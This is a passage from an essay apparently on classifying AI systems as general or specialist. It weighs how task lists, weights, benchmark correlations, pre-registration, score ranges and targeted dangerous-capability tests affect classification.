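|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with GDPval's tasks | narrow | narrow | possibly general |
| Regulator, with the Commission's criterion | narrow | narrow | probably general |
| Use, with ChatGPT's topics | narrow | narrow | depends on its other skills |
| Panel that covers many subjects | narrow | probably narrow | probably general |
| Panel of biologists | narrow | possibly general | probably narrow |
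| Adversarial tester | little to test | test for biological harm | test for cyberattacks |

The chess engine is easy to classify because it can't attempt most of the tasks on any of these lists. Changing the weights among those tasks doesn't affect its classification. It counts as general only on a list made up almost entirely of chess.

Whether Evo 2 counts as general depends mainly on how finely the people choosing the tasks divide biology. A panel of biologists might list predicting the effects of mutations, finding genes and designing new sequences as separate tasks, and Evo 2 could then cover much of the list. Someone who lists occupations or chat topics would give these tasks very little weight. The Commission's criterion excludes both Evo 2 and ESM3 because of their type of output. A government would probably want to classify Evo 2 mainly because of the risk that it could help someone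 make a pathogen more dangerous, but most of these classifications don't measure that risk.

The choosers disagree most about the coding model. Its developer could publish only coding results and call it a specialist, perhaps to avoid rules for general systems. However, a coding model built from a general language model can usually still write letters and answer medical questions, unless further training has damaged those abilities. Because the model generates text, the Commission's criterion would include it if its training used enough compute. With the task weights from ChatGPT, its score depends almost entirely on tasks its developer never advertises. A sensible chooser would therefore test what the model can do instead of relying on what its developer sells it for.

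### Whether any list can represent general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as broad measures of progress towards general AI. They say this creates a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people claim it measures. A benchmark can measure performance on its own tasks accurately without measuring anything that should be called general ability. If they are right, this problem remains whoever chooses the tasks, although a better chooser would improve the list.

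One reply is that language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which suggests that the tests have something in common. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The correlation between BBH, a reasoning test, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, was 0.96, so replacing BBH with MMLU-Pro would hardly matter for these models. All six tests together behaved like about two independent ones.

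The pattern has limits even among language models. Sha and Zhao prove that if the correlation between two tests is ρ, no average of them with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For ρ = 0.96, this maximum is 0.99, so one number can represent both tests very well. In a subset of 188 models, a mathematics test and a test of multi-step reasoning had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a maximum of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, their correlation was about 0.5, which gives a maximum of 0.87. How well a single score represents several abilities therefore depends on which systems we compare.

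The pattern is least likely to hold for specialist systems. We can't use Stockfish's chess rating to infer how well it translates text, or Evo 2's accuracy at predicting mutations to infer how well it does accounts. So the reply to Raji and colleagues may work for ranking ordinary language models, but it gives little help with the systems whose classification is most in dispute.

### Publishing the list and weights first

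A chooser who publishes the tasks, the weights and the pass mark before testing can't adjust them to suit the results. To prevent the selection that occurred on Chatbot Arena, the chooser also has to announce how many versions of a system will be tested. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number, for example to three private versions at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

Publishing the tasks early makes it easier to train for the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how many tasks a developer has to target. Under one rule, a model wins if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. A model that loses to a rival on 13 of 20 tasks matches or beats that rival on only 7, so its developer has to target at least three more. Training on similar material can be very effective. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena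 data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The chooser can limit this by publishing the categories and weights but keeping most of the questions secret. OpenAI did something similar when it released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. If it had picked those 220 at random, there would be at least a 95% chance that a model that had never seen any of the tasks would have average scores on the released and unreleased tasks within about 0.10 of each other. If a model scored higher on the released tasks by more than that, it would be good evidence that the model had been trained on them.

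A published list can still be bad. Someone can raise a subject's weight by listing nearly the same test twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example in which a third party's new measurements of thirteen benchmarks became extra entries. When every entry had equal weight, these benchmarks' share of the total rose from 33.8% to 44.1%. A method that reduces the weight of overlapping entries limited the rise to about two percentage points. But someone must still judge how similar two tests must be to count as one, and when the list is out of date.

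### Reporting the range of scores

When people disagree about weights, each can name the weightings they would accept, and the tester can report a system's lowest and highest scores across all of them. In the earlier example, if the accepted weights on programming range from 4.2% to 35%, the system's score ranges from 0.613 to 0.705. The system then passes a threshold of 0.60 and fails one of 0.75 under every accepted weighting. At a threshold of 0.65, the result depends on the weights, and the tester should report this.

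This is easy to calculate because averages change linearly with the weights, so it is enough to check the most extreme weightings. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run a shop, ranks seven models on a weighted average of business results, reliability and continuity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads under all three weightings it reports, so it also leads under any mixture of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol when reliability has 20% of the weight (0.552 to 0.538) but behind when it has 40% (0.608 to 0.619). With continuity held at 10%, the two tie when reliability has about 31%.

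Other rankings are less stable. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random weightings of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. With weightings close to equal, the leader changed in only 12%. They also found that the choice of tests affected the ranking more than the weights did. Dropping MMLU-Pro alone, the test that overlapped most with another, moved the leader to fourth place.

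A range is therefore useful only if people agree on the list of tasks and accept a limited set of weightings. If one person insists on allowing any weighting, the lowest possible average is the score on the worst task. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth on a public leaderboard by its average but twelfth by its weakest result, a score of 0.28 on a hard mathematics test. Someone also has to exclude unreasonable weightings. Stockfish gets nearly full marks with all the weight on chess and none with all the weight on translation, so a range that includes both weightings shows only that Stockfish can play chess and can't translate.

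### Asking about specified dangerous tasks

If the purpose of classifying a system is to prevent harm, testing whether it can do certain dangerous tasks makes more sense than asking whether it is general. A tester might check whether the coding model can break into a particular kind of company network, or whether Evo 2 helps a trained biologist make a virus spread more easily. Each task is assessed separately, so nobody has to decide how much virology should count relative to network security. The duty to take precautions would then apply to any system that can do one of these tasks, however narrow it is, and not to a general system that can do none of them.

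This removes the weights, but someone still has to write the list and decide how much help is too much. The result also depends on the number of attempts. If the coding model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a network, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. A tester who stops after ten could easily call it incapable. Even a hundred failures out of a hundred attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% per attempt (at 95% confidence), which might be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. The tester also has to decide which tools the system may use and how much to train it for the task, since a real attacker might give it tools and train it further.

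Breadth still matters for decisions that don't concern danger. A business that wants one system for its whole staff needs to know how well the system does across many tasks, and it can decide how much weight to give each task. Jung and colleagues built a tool for this, in which users select topics from the LMArena data, set a weight for each and see how the models' ranking changes. In their example, a team building a tutoring app for teenagers leaves out software and AI topics, keeps those related to education and school subjects, and gives more weight to broadly important abilities, such as fitting an explanation to its audience. The team doesn't have to justify its weights to anyone else, but a regulator that uses the word "general" to decide which companies must publish documentation has to justify its choice of tasks, because the companies must comply even if they would have chosen other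 tasks.
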